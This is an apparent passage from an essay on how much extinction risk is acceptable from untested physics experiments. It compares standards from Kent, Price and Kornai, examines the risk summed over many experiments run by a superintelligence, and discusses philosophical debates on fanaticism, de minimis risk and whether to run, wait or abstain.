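The figure of 1,000 was an illustration, but Price gets a similar one from airline safety. About 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year make about one accident per ten million flights. Price suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. But airline passengers choose to fly, and nobody would ask most people on Earth about a doomsday experiment.

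### Kent's standard

Kent wanted a far stricter limit. Dar and colleagues had used a supernova argument to put the risk from ten years of RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplied by the world's population, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought that RHIC would never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the limit was not enough to show that it was safe. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called this multiplication "absurd", but his critics needed some way to compare a small chance of killing everyone with a certainty of killing a few, and multiplying is the obvious one.

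Kent looked for a better limit in British policy on nuclear waste, under which regulators required the risk from rare natural events at a disposal site to stay below one in a million per year for the people most exposed. Such an event would typically kill about five people. The world's population was about a billion times that, so a consistent policy would require the risk of killing everyone to be a billion times lower, or well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

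Future generations make the demand stricter still. If ten billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, the number of future lives would be:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷

That is ten million times the number of people alive at once. If all those lives count equally, the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. Kent admitted that counting them equally is controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss if future people never exist. He suggested asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. People who answer no have little reason to demand a limit lower than 10⁻¹⁵.

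Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die of other causes.

The table compares these limits with a floor of 2 × 10⁻⁶, for an experiment that takes a year.

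| Standard | Highest acceptable risk | How far the floor exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expected deaths (Ord and colleagues) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 13 times |
| Airline safety (Price) | 10⁻⁷ | 20 times |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 2,000 times |
| Nuclear waste policy (Kent) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 billion times |
| The same, with future lives (Kent) | 10⁻²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ times |

The floor fails every test, but a second line of evidence that reduced it by a factor of 20 would be enough to meet the first two. No reasoner is likely to justify a credence of 10⁻²² about untested physics, so applying Kent's strictest limit would in practice forbid all such experiments. Kent conceded that his limits might be too strict because they leave out the benefits of research, but pointed out that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible.

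### One error in 10⁶⁴ operations

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) considered a different danger, an AI that destroys humanity, and derived a much smaller limit of one error in 10⁶⁴ operations. He wanted this danger to be no greater than the natural background rate of mass extinctions, which he put at one every 10⁸ years. He pictured the disaster as an AI "pushing the wrong button" because of a logical error. To cover any future hardware, he allowed for one operation per Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and put the total at 10⁵⁶ operations a year, or 10⁶⁴ in 10⁸ years.

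Kornai argued that no physical safety device could meet this standard. Physicists know the strength of the electron's magnetism to about 12 digits, but the strength of gravity to only four, and gaining one more digit usually takes at least two decades. He therefore looked to mathematics, where a proof can hold without measurement.

Long proofs did not satisfy Kornai either. He imagined offering mathematicians $100 each if the classification of finite simple groups is correct and instant death if it is not, and expected few takers. But he thought most people who knew the proof of Sylow's first theorem, a basic result about groups, would happily take the same bet on that theorem. Two people had formalized it in two weeks, in 350 lines. He planned to find a similarly simple proof that any rational agent must behave morally.

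The figure of 10⁶⁴ is not a good target for a doomsday experiment. It contains an arithmetic mistake. One operation per Planck time is about 6 × 10⁵⁰ a year, which would make the limit roughly one error in 10⁵⁹. Most of the exponent also comes from using a processor that fast, which nobody knows how to build. For a computer that performs a billion operations per second, the same reasoning gives about one error in 10²⁵. The calculation also counts every error as fatal, although most would be harmless.

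Kornai also compared digits of precision with chances of failure, which are different things. We don't need 64 digits of precision to see that a collision at the LHC has hundreds of millions of times less energy than it would take to push the Higgs field over its barrier. Kornai's method relies on this distinction, because he recommends crude bounds that give up precision to gain reliability.

His distrust of long proofs is outdated too. He described a 255-page proof about groups that took 15 people, many of them part-time, six years to formalize, whereas Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. A short theorem is still easier to state correctly. But even a short theorem about a collider is only as reliable as the physics it assumes, unlike Sylow's theorem, which is only about abstract groups.

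### Many experiments

A superintelligence might run a great many experiments. If each of a million has an independent risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻² ≈ 86%

If every experiment explored different untested conditions, the risks might be close to independent. Each experiment's risk would then have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ to keep the total below Ord and colleagues' 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

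The risk does not add up across runs if the 2 × 10⁻⁶ is the superintelligence's credence in a single law that would make every run fatal. A harmless first run would refute that law, so a million runs are no more dangerous than one.

A law might also give each run only a small chance of disaster. In the refined ledger, the theory has a 10⁻³ chance of being wrong, and a wrong theory has a 2 × 10⁻³ chance of leading to disaster. If that second chance applies independently to each run, a wrong theory would almost certainly lead to disaster within a million runs, so the total risk rises to about 10⁻³. This is 500 times the risk of a single run, but much less than 86%. After 1,000 harmless runs, the chance that the theory is wrong in this way falls from 10⁻³ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, unless an observer selection effect weakens the evidence.

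It therefore makes more sense to set a risk limit for a whole programme of experiments than for each one. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, makes a similar argument about seat belts. The risk on a single drive is tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, so wearing a seat belt is best seen as a general policy.

### When tiny probabilities take over

Expected deaths are a special case of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Choosing whatever has the highest expected value works well for ordinary risks, but when the stakes are vast, almost impossible outcomes can determine the choice. If vacuum decay would prevent 10⁴⁰ future lives, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would mean an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than Earth's present population. A floor that looked negligible would then be a reason to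 cancel the experiment.

Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning, however small the probability, "fanaticism". Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates it with a choice between two charities. One will certainly save a life with a $2,000 donation. The other funds research that has a minuscule chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the distant future. Expected value favours the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. This conflicts with Wilkinson's own intuition, but he accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

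In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why it is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

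Anyone who wants to avoid this has to either refuse one of the trades, however much it offers for a slight extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas construct the same puzzle for losses, the version that matters for a doomsday experiment. They find it especially hard to believe that additional suffering eventually stops mattering.

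One way to refuse a trade is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. But then the importance of saving lives on Earth may depend on how many happy lives there have been in remote galaxies, even though that number seems irrelevant. Wilkinson raises a similar objection about events in ancient Egypt.

Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas call the usual version "fatally flawed", because the answer depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. Ten more years of life could be one likely outcome or a huge number of slightly different ones, each too improbable to count. *Against the de minimis principle* objects that a threshold can mean ignoring even a person's certain death. A superintelligence with a threshold of one in 100,000 could also dismiss each of the million independent experiments, although together they would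 probably end the world.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule. It ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability, and still uses them to break ties. Even this version might not let us ignore the risk from a doomsday experiment. If humanity already had a 1% chance of extinction from other causes and the rule ignored only the worst 0.01% of possibilities, an extra extinction risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would still count almost in full.

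Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to defend ignoring small risks with a measure of risk that does not use probabilities. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that some arguments for fanaticism work only against implausible kinds of moderation, and that the others also raise problems for fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes between the extremes.

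This dispute matters much less if the floor is two in a million. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most\*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian* that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. By the reasoning in the forum post on fanaticism, such habits are really policies about larger, lifetime risks, but a superintelligence's programme of experiments also needs a policy. At 10⁻³⁰, the answer may well depend on the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Price acknowledges that his principle might seem to prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster is big enough. He answers that the estimated risks from AI are far from tiny, but this doesn't resolve the problem for an experiment whose risk really is 10⁻³⁰.

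### Running, waiting and abstaining

If we count only people alive today, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ means an expected loss of about 16,000 lives. An experiment would have to save more than that to be better than abstaining. If we count Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, it would have to save more than 200 billion. Satisfying a physicist's curiosity is unlikely to be worth that many lives.

Reducing some other risk of extinction could justify the experiment's risk. The number of future lives then hardly matters, because it multiplies both the expected loss from the experiment and the expected loss it prevents. An experiment that led to a perfect defence against asteroids would remove an extinction risk of about 10⁻⁹ per year, and would take 2,000 years to make up for the risk of running it. If humanity instead faced a one in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, an experiment that was certain to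 remove it would make up for its own risk within a day. Vacuum decay complicates the comparison because it might also destroy life on other planets, which no benefit to humanity would offset.

Even if running an experiment is better than never running it, waiting may be better still. Suppose ten more years of research would cut the risk from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. For the asteroid defence, the delay would add an extinction risk of only 10⁻⁸, and the research would remove 180 times as much. For the danger of one in 1,000 per year, the delay would add about 1%, so waiting would be far more dangerous than going ahead. Most questions in fundamental physics are more like the first case, since the answer will be just as interesting in ten years.

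Kent thought that delaying RHIC for more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could "almost certainly" have lowered the limits on its risk. He accepted that a stricter policy would delay some experiments and rule out others, and rejected the attitude that every interesting experiment has to go ahead. He also wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the result. The Space Shuttle illustrates why this matters. According to Price, NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

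Waiting is worthwhile only if we could learn more about the risk in the meantime. If no new instrument, natural trial or low-energy measurement could distinguish the safe law from the dangerous one, the risk would be the same after a thousand years, and the choice would be between running the experiment and giving it up.
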